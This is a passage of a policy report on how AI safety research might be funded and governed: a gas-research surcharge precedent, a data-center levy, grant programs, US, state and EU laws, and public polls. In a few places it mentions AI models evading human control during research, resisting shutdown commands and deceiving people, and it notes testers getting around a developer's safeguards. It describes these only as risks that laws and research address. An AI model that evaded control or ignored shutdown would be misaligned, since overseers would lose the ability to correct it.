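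Others mostly gave advice. California asked GRI to speed up its hydrogen research, give environmental research a higher priority and get appliance manufacturers to share costs. GRI agreed to pass these requests to its planners. The Ridge Street Neighborhood Association, which represented poor consumers in Charlottesville, Virginia, complained that consumers had too little representation. FERC rejected the complaint but repeated that GRI must keep consumer representatives on its advisory bodies and let them participate meaningfully.

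GRI also set up an Advisory Council, at FERC's urging, to hear from scientists, engineers, economists, consumers and environmentalists. The council could comment on the program to GRI and FERC, but FERC decided how much GRI could collect.

### Charging customers for research on appliances

Colorado's utility commission argued that FERC had no authority to approve research on furnaces, solar heating or fuel cells, because FERC regulated pipelines and not appliances. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1981, reasoning that a furnace that burned less gas would make the gas supply last longer and help keep bills down, so the people paying for the research would benefit from it.

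The same court had recently stopped FERC from making gas customers underwrite a coal gasification plant that would cost more than a billion dollars. Van Pelt thought GRI's program was different because it spread modest sums over many lines of research and included no commercial demonstration plants.

By 1988 gas was plentiful, and some of GRI's research aimed to create new demand for it. A group of industrial customers sued, arguing that new demand would raise the price they paid. In *Process Gas Consumers Group v. FERC*, Silberman (1989) imagined a project that let half of all households using electricity switch to gas. The project might be good for the country, but existing gas customers would pay for the research and then pay more for their gas, which Silberman compared to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army". The court told FERC to approve such research only if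 success would, on balance, benefit the existing classes of customers paying for it.

FERC tried again, and the customers sued again. Wald (1991), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. FERC*, went through the research by type.

- **Better versions of equipment that customers already used.** The court allowed this research, which GRI expected to save consumers about $2.4 billion.
- **New equipment for existing customers, such as gas air conditioning.** The court allowed this too, except for an industrial refrigeration project that GRI itself expected to cost customers more than it saved them.
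- **New uses for gas, such as gas-powered vehicles.** The court struck down FERC's approval, because nearly all the savings would go to people who were not yet gas customers.

FERC had defended the refrigeration and vehicle projects partly by arguing that they would make the air cleaner. Wald replied that FERC could not count this benefit, because cleaner air might benefit gas customers as citizens but did not benefit them as gas customers.

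That reasoning would be a serious problem for an AI levy that a utility commission created on its own authority. The commission could probably charge data centers for research on using less electricity, but safer AI models would benefit data-center owners in the same way that cleaner air benefited gas customers. However, the court was interpreting the Natural Gas Act and FERC's own rules, and a legislature could write a law with a broader purpose.

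### How competition ended the surcharge

The surcharge depended on pipelines being able to pass it on to customers. Each pipeline owed GRI a fixed share of the budget, even if it collected less. This did not matter while customers paid the full regulated price, but in the late 1980s new rules made pipelines compete, and customers who could go elsewhere demanded discounts. Pipelines then had to pay part of the research bill out of their own profits. Two of them, ANR and United Gas, resigned from GRI.

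From 1993, FERC let pipelines discount the surcharge and send GRI only what they collected. This kept most pipelines from leaving, but it made paying for research nearly optional. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, described the resulting free-rider problem at a public conference in 1997. Everyone would benefit from the research whether or not they paid, so each had a reason not to pay, and if everyone reasoned that way there would be no research.

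The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission agreed, and in *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) it proposed a compulsory surcharge on all gas in interstate pipelines, including pipelines that had left the Gas Research Institute (GRI). The money would pay only for "core" research with widely shared benefits, such as safety, environmental and basic research. GRI estimated that its core projects cost $90 million a year. Companies that wanted other research would fund it voluntarily.

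Opposition forced a settlement instead, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998). Funding under the settlement fell from $164 million in 1998 to $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004, then became entirely voluntary, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later confirmed. In 2000, GRI merged with another gas research body to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). By 2017, 30 states had approved some research funding through gas bills, but GTI received only about $15 million a year from this source, less than a tenth of GRI's 1988 budget even before adjusting for inflation.

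### Was the research worth the money?

*How the Gas Research Institute Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* credits GRI's program with 132 commercial products, processes or techniques and with benefits of $11 billion to $132 billion, at least seven times its cost. Edelstein, who worked for GTI, gives lower benefit-to-cost ratios, between four and nine to one. Edelstein's examples include the first furnace with an efficiency above 90% and GRI's support for an early horizontal well in the Barnett shale in Texas in 1991.

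There are good reasons to discount these numbers. In the 1991 case, GRI had reduced one project's expected costs by more than 80% because customers might not adopt the technology, but had counted its benefits in full. GRI's share of the credit for the later shale gas boom is also unclear, since the Department of Energy and private drillers paid for research too. Still, the surcharge was so small that a few successes could have repaid it. Edelstein estimates that the furnaces alone save households over $1 billion a year, which is several times what GRI spent annually in its best-funded years.

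### What carries over to AI

GRI is a useful model in several respects. A charge too small for most customers to notice funded a large research program for two decades. An independent body managed the research, so the regulator could review the general plan without running experiments itself. The failure of voluntary funding suggests that an AI levy should apply to every data center in the territory.

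The differences between the gas industry and AI developers are at least as important as the similarities. The gas industry set up the Gas Research Institute itself, and wanted much of the research because it helped sell gas. Gas prices were already regulated, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could add a charge without a new tax. AI developers do not sell at regulated prices, and they compete far more directly than gas distributors in separate territories did. They would probably welcome public research on cheaper computing, but some would resist paying for research that might show their products to be dangerous.

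A levy on electricity would also reach developers only indirectly, because the company that owns the data center would pay it and then try to recover the cost from its tenants. In the United States, states set most retail electricity prices, so a national levy would probably need an act of Congress. A state could act alone, and California already charges customers of its large private utilities to fund energy research through the Electric Program Investment Charge.

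### A levy of $1 per megawatt-hour

Suppose every data center in the world paid $1 for each megawatt-hour of electricity it used. At the 2025 level of about 485 terawatt-hours, the levy would raise:

485 million MWh × $1 = $485 million a year

No government can tax every data center in the world, so an actual levy would raise less than a global one. Virginia's data centers used roughly 34 terawatt-hours in 2023, so a levy of $1 per megawatt-hour would have raised $34 million there. Most of the world's data centers also do work other than AI, so banks, hospitals and video services would pay much of the levy. A legislature could exempt them by defining AI data centers, as British Columbia has done, but the levy would then raise less or need a higher rate.

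The levy would be much easier for a developer to bear than the research conditions a utility might impose. A one-gigawatt campus would pay about $7.9 million a year, or less than 0.1% of the cost of owning and running it, so hardly any developers would move a data center to avoid the levy.

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. If two thirds of that went to research, and safety work took 6% of research computing all year, as it did in one week of July, the company's safety computing alone would cost about $700 million a year, more than the levy's $485 million.

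A levy could pay for many more researchers. At $250,000 per researcher, including overheads, $485 million would employ about 1,900, probably more than worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. They would also need some computing power, so the actual number would be smaller. A levy would most help research that needs many people but little computing power, such as theory, studies of how people use AI, and experiments on small models.

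### Public computing, grants and partnerships

Governments already pay for AI research in several ways, mostly from general taxes. The table uses figures from UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026). It also uses the terms of California's 2025 law and British government announcements. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main American funder of basic science outside medicine.

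| Program | Money | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center (US) | $35 million over five years | Scientists propose projects that need computing |
| NSF state and regional hubs (US) | $100 million, for 10 hubs at first | Regional partnerships and their users |
| CalCompute (California) | No sum in the founding law | Not yet settled |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million by February 2026 | A government institute lists problems, and scientists propose projects |
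| Research agreements with developers (US and UK) | Mainly staff time and access to models | Officials and the developer together |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024, giving scientists computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. Researchers at American institutions applied with short proposals, and work on safe and trustworthy AI had priority in the first call. Companies donated some of the resources. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for its models, for research on safety and the effects of AI on society.

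The $35 million pays for a center that will run a national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply computing, and help scientists use it. This is far less than the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force recommended for the full resource in 2023. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) reports a further $24.5 million for a platform that helps scientists share data. It also reports that NAIRR's official name is now the National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing, which doesn't mention AI. The change presumably follows President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to comply with that order.

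NSF says the regional hubs will bring in state and local governments as partners. This gives states that host data centers a way to get computing power for their universities without bargaining over building permits. But the whole $100 million would buy only about two megawatts of AI data center, roughly a seven-hundredth of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that researchers' demand and hardware costs are both growing faster than public investment.

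CalCompute would be a public computing cluster for California. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI calls for a 14-member group to design it, with seats for universities, labor unions, public-interest advocates and technical experts. This would give residents' representatives an unusual say in who uses the cluster and for what. The group's plan is due by January 1, 2027, but under the law the whole project depends on the legislature funding it.

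The Alignment Project is closer to what a safety levy might fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a list of open problems in keeping AI systems under control and invited researchers to propose ways to solve them. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with computing power from Amazon. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and Anthropic is also a backer, so developers are helping to pay for a research agenda that a public body wrote.

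Research agreements give governments access to unreleased models, which they cannot get through funding alone. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models before and after release and to work with it on safety research. In December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the institute's British counterpart that includes research on monitoring a model's reasoning. These agreements are voluntary, so a developer can turn down a topic it doesn't want to study.

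The largest government payments to developers have been for defense. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Each contract could be worth several times the Alignment Project's whole budget. Governments can direct some of a developer's work by becoming customers, but so far they have done this much more for defense than for safety.

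### Does the money change what developers do?

Most of this money pays for research separate from the developers' own. A university team with a NAIRR allocation can study a question that OpenAI has neglected, but this won't change what OpenAI's researchers work on. If the public mainly wants an answer to the question, the university's work may be enough. A new treatment for a neglected disease, for example, is just as useful whether a university or an AI developer finds it.

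Public funding isn't enough when the research only matters if developers use it. A method for detecting deception in AI models, for example, protects nobody until companies apply it to the models they release. Developers do sometimes adopt outside research. In 2022 a group based largely at Stanford, with NSF among its funders, published FlashAttention, a faster way to run a central calculation in language models, and developers adopted it widely because it saved them time and money. It also made models cheaper to train, so publicly funded research can speed up capabilities whether or not the public wants that.

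Testing agreements have changed developers' work more directly. In 2025 American government researchers found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers found ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company restructured part of the safeguards in response. These changes were to products and safeguards, and cases in which a public grant led a developer to take up a new research question are harder to find.

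Public money can also pay for work that a developer would have funded anyway. In 1980, the pipeline company Texas Eastern wanted gas customers to pay $3.5 million toward a project to extract gas from coal seams in Alabama. FERC refused, partly because three partners were already covering 75% of the cost, apparently with ordinary financing, and the gas looked likely to sell for more than it cost to produce. An agency could similarly check whether a developer that asks for a safety grant would do the work without it. This would be harder, because FERC could see the project's finances, while outsiders rarely know what a developer already plans to study.

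Paying universities avoids subsidizing a developer directly, but a developer might still cut its own work on a problem once public researchers take it up. An agency could limit the risk by funding questions that developers have little commercial reason to study, such as how their products affect people who never use them. But developers also have the least reason to act on the answers to those questions. GRI's efficient furnace spread because it saved its buyers money. A grant can pay for inventing a safety method, but if the method makes a model slower or more expensive, getting every developer to use it would probably take a law.

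## Laws that forbid, require or delay research

A legislature can regulate the research of every developer in its territory, whoever owns the data centers. Few AI laws or bills do so; most control something that happens before or after the research.

| What the law controls | Example | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | A proposed national halt to construction | Developers get less computing power and choose what to cut |
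| Releasing models | Government testing before release | Developers can still train a model and use it themselves |
| Disclosing risks | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Developers must study some risks well enough to describe them |
| Doing research | A proposed ban on AI that builds better AI | Some experiments become illegal |

### The Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which applies the campaigners' idea of leverage nationwide. Its sponsors want to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the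 AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Under the Senate bill, a site is an AI data center if its computers develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks designed for at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test might include a very large scientific supercomputer. The bill would stop projects already under construction as well as new ones, and forbid upgrades to existing sites.

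Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws meeting several conditions and had expressly ended the moratorium.

- Federal officials must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, partly through policies that prevent job losses.
- New data centers must not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to reject them.

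The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start immediately, when even the United States would lack such laws, so American companies could probably export AI chips to almost no country. This would make it harder for developers to avoid the moratorium by building abroad.

The bill uses data centers to force Congress to make decisions about AI, but none of its conditions concerns research. If Congress required approval only for products, a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each data center's water, noise, wages and finances, but not on what its computers were used for.

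The moratorium could still slow research considerably. Suppose a developer's research computing would have quadrupled in a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending has grown, but the moratorium froze it. Under the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, with labor unchanged, research would be about 46% slower at the end of the year than without the moratorium, since 4^−0.45 is roughly 0.54. The developer would decide which research to cut, and the bill would not stop it from cutting safety research first.

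### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which deals with research directly. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work and as any AI that can plan humanity's destruction or loss of power and carry out the plan.

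The bill would work in stages.

1. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once.
2. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence hires its staff and writes safety rules, and the pause ends.
3. Companies that build or sell advanced AI then need a charter from the department.
4. They submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

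The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from other systems, such as the ability to ignore a shutdown command. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The most far-reaching part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits, which are characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or using a system with any of six listed traits, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter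 AI. By their own account, the bill would outlaw models that developers already use.

The sponsors could reply that the bill is meant to stop those models. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A model that is good at biology research may also be good at AI research, because both involve writing code and analyzing experiments.

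Without an exception, the law could also forbid some safety research. The capacity to deceive people is another precursor trait on the list, and safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. This bill and the moratorium will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

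### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems. Casar thought some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna had planned a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a broader bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

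A ban of this kind would fit the argument from risk better than a halt on construction, because it would apply to a dangerous kind of experiment wherever the developer got its electricity. But it would have to define the experiments it forbids. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the superintelligence bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

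Automated research is hard to regulate because developers automate gradually. A model may write code for a researcher one month and choose which experiments to run a few months later. Congress could limit the share of research computing that AI directs, a figure that Anthropic has tried to estimate. Congress could instead require a person to approve each major experiment, but a tired employee might approve hundreds without reading them.

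### Amodei's plan

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose risks. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough and wanted an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

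Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a way to control the overall pace of frontier development

A proposed speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. But he thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

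The rule would delay research by less than the full waiting period, because researchers could keep using the older model. Suppose the next model would take eight months to build with the old model's help and four months with the new one's. After a 90-day wait, researchers would have done three eighths of the work, and the rest would take another two and a half months, so the project would take five and a half months instead of four. With a 60-day wait, it would take five. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems, but the developer would still choose what to study.

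David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Requiring audits and embedded evaluators could favor that company if smaller rivals couldn't afford them. The wait is a less obvious example of capture, since it most restricts the developer with the best model. But if every developer had to wait equally long, the leader could keep its lead.

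Some critics of the industry distrust Amodei for almost the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier version of the plan, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. These objections favor having public officials set the pace, which the November plan partly does. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) instead asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. The letter presented this as a stopgap, because AI might advance faster than governments could act.

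Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, find capture mostly in efforts to weaken or avoid rules. They identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. The study doesn't measure how common capture is overall, but it shows why opposing a safety law doesn't prove independence from the industry.

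### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The laws that states have passed are much milder. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

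SB 53 mostly does not regulate research. The important exception is that large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, such as a model evading human control while it helps with research. The public does not see these summaries, but they give officials some information about what happens inside a developer before it releases a model.

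An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before they trained a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of academic experts to advise on a replacement. They published a draft report, took public comments and recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on the report for SB 53.

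Advocacy groups were more directly involved in SB 53 than in most decisions about data centers. In California, outside organizations can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and finding support. SB 53's sponsors included Encode, a student-founded AI advocacy group, and the Secure AI Project. They helped to pass a law after the veto, but the state dropped its proposed conditions on training.

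New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Advocacy groups campaigned for it, and technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

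A threshold based on computing power can also go out of date. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, so SB 53's duties for new frontier models may not apply to them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments increasingly agree on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but still disagree about definitions and scope.

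### The EU code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The law still applies to Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

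The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Act's code of practice still covers development, because companies cannot properly assess a model if they wait until its release. Signatories agree to evaluate models at set points during development and to study four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In practice, these commitments require some safety research, though the developer chooses most of the methods.

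Nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups, joined the drafting. Independent experts led working groups and revised the text after several rounds of written comments. Developers also had separate workshops with these experts, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

Birhane and colleagues say that the drafters weakened the code at every stage, until protections for human rights were optional. Groups worried about catastrophic risks did better, since all four compulsory topics are close to their concerns. This may be partly because developers already tested for several of those risks and could accept such duties with little extra effort.

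### Conditions on federal land

The US government briefly tried to influence what developers did with their models by attaching conditions to data-center sites. In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal land for large AI data centers. Companies would pay all construction costs and supply enough clean electricity to match their use. They would also have to meet security standards and evaluate the national-security implications of AI models they developed there.

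Under the duty to evaluate models, the developer would have to do a certain kind of research in return for the land. Like a city selling its own land, the government could ask for this more easily than a county issuing a permit could. But the condition covered only models developed at the site, so a developer that disliked it could train a model elsewhere and use the federal site to serve customers.

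A new president can revoke a condition that rests only on an executive order. President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, before anyone found out how well its condition would have worked. The same document sped up federal reviews of data centers. The Energy Department continued to offer land for lease, but without Biden's terms. Trump had already revoked a 2023 order that required developers to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

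### Government control over releases

The Trump administration has since become much more involved in AI model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains.

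On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models, giving only vague national-security reasons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely and restored them on July 1. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

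These actions concerned releases, but export controls can affect research too. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An order barring foreign nationals from access to a model could therefore keep some of the developer's own researchers from working on it.

The arrangement gives officials considerable power over developers but gives the public very little. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the government for relying on powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the affected company. It wants Congress to replace those powers.

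A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is one example of a more formal system. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models, and developers could not release them without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Unlike the present framework, such a law would have published terms that companies and the public could challenge.

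### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state laws, and several politicians want it to override those on AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and the Senate considered its own version. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban because AI was changing too quickly and there was no federal law to replace the state ones (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

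That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order is not a ban on state AI regulation, although Birhane and colleagues describe it as one. A state that expects a lawsuit may still decide not to pass an AI law.

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set federal rules on frontier safety and override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its advanced hacking abilities, persuaded her to join.

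The main argument for a federal override of state laws is that developers cannot train a separate model for every state. But disclosure laws can coexist more easily than conflicting bans, because a company can often send similar reports to each state. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants people to keep their existing right to sue over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would allow an override only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

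An override would also change who can influence developers. Encode could help draft a law in Sacramento with far fewer resources than it would need in Washington. If Congress set a weak national rule and barred states from going further, a small advocacy group would lose its most accessible legislatures. A political fund backed by Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has promised tens of millions of dollars for industry-friendly policies. Yet in November 2026 Brockman joined Sam Altman in calling for shared limits on superintelligence, so a company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of which law it would accept.

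### Free speech

American laws about research must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech. Scientific papers are clearly protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating information is speech, and a developer could argue that training a model creates information.

But training a model is also a physical act, and governments have more freedom to regulate acts than ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a strong enough reason.

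A ban on a dangerous kind of experiment would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge, especially if researchers could still discuss and publish their ideas. The government already restricts who may work with certain deadly viruses. A ban would be much harder to defend if legislators wanted to prevent an unwelcome finding, for example by forbidding research on whether AI reduces wages.

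Governments can require a company to test a product for safety before selling it, as they do with medicines. But a law that made a developer study an unrelated public question and publish its conclusions would look more like compelled speech. Even disclosure rules can fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could similarly object to having to describe catastrophic risks, though SB 53 lets each company write its own plan.

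The government has more freedom when it pays for the research, but it cannot use the money to control everything else a recipient says. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money. Congress could choose what its grants paid for, but could not make the groups adopt its view as their own. A science agency could likewise pay a developer to study deception by AI models, but a requirement that the developer also endorse the government's view of AI risk would be hard to defend in court.

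## Polls, citizen panels and consultations

Almost anyone can answer a survey or send a comment to a government department. Polls, citizen panels and consultations let the public give advice, but whoever receives it decides what to do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and both changed some of their rules afterward. Developers ask the public what to research much less often.

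### From opinions to a recommendation

The organizers of polls, citizen panels and consultations have to decide who takes part, what to ask and how to combine the answers. It also matters whether anyone has a duty to respond to the results.

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | How organizers combine the answers | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample that resembles the population | Choose among fixed answers | Count them, with adjustments for groups the sample missed | Nobody |
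| Online voting | A sample or volunteers | Write short statements and vote on other people's | Keep the statements with the widest support | The sponsor, if it promised to |
| Citizen panel | Usually a few dozen people chosen by lot | Question experts and discuss | Members vote on a joint report | The sponsor, if it promised to |
| Government consultation | Anyone who sends a comment | Reply to a document that officials wrote | Officials read and summarize the comments | Depends on the law |

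Citizen panels take more work to run than polls or consultations. Organizers typically send thousands of invitations, then draw lots among those who accept so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members spend several days hearing from experts and discussing the subject before they vote. They can consider trade-offs too complex to explain in a poll question, but a panel costs far more per person than a poll.

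AI developers have paid for a few panels. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) mentions a citizens' jury on decisions made by algorithms, which Google DeepMind ran with Britain's Royal Society of Arts, and assemblies on climate misinformation, which Meta organized with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. These panels discussed how companies use technology and did not cover their research agendas.

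Advice has the most force when somebody with legal power has to deal with it. In 1977, for example, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could turn the advice of the residents' review board into an ordinance. An American agency must usually take public comments before issuing a binding regulation, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. An agency that invites comments only to write a report has no comparable duty to address objections.

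### What the 2026 polls found

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same main result, 63%, from a February poll. But only 19% of Pew's respondents thought the pace was about right, while 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. The three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so that poll probably did not offer "not sure". If so, some AP-NORC respondents who said the pace was about right may have had no real opinion.

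In a poll at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor.

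The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI models had improved greatly in those three years.

### Why these answers do not rank research topics

A politician could reasonably conclude from these polls that voters want slower AI development and more rules, but a research director would struggle to draw such a definite conclusion. Someone who says AI is developing too fast might want developers to stop training stronger models, to keep training them but delay their release, or to move staff into safety research.

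The AP-NORC pollsters also asked what the government should prioritize. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. About half gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. These answers are useful to Congress, but respondents did not have to give up one goal to get more of another. Developers do have to make such choices, because a chip running one experiment can't be used for another at the same time.

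Some pollsters make people choose their biggest concern. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. A developer that set its research agenda by these answers would study power grids first, but the respondents were presumably thinking about their electricity bills rather than about research.

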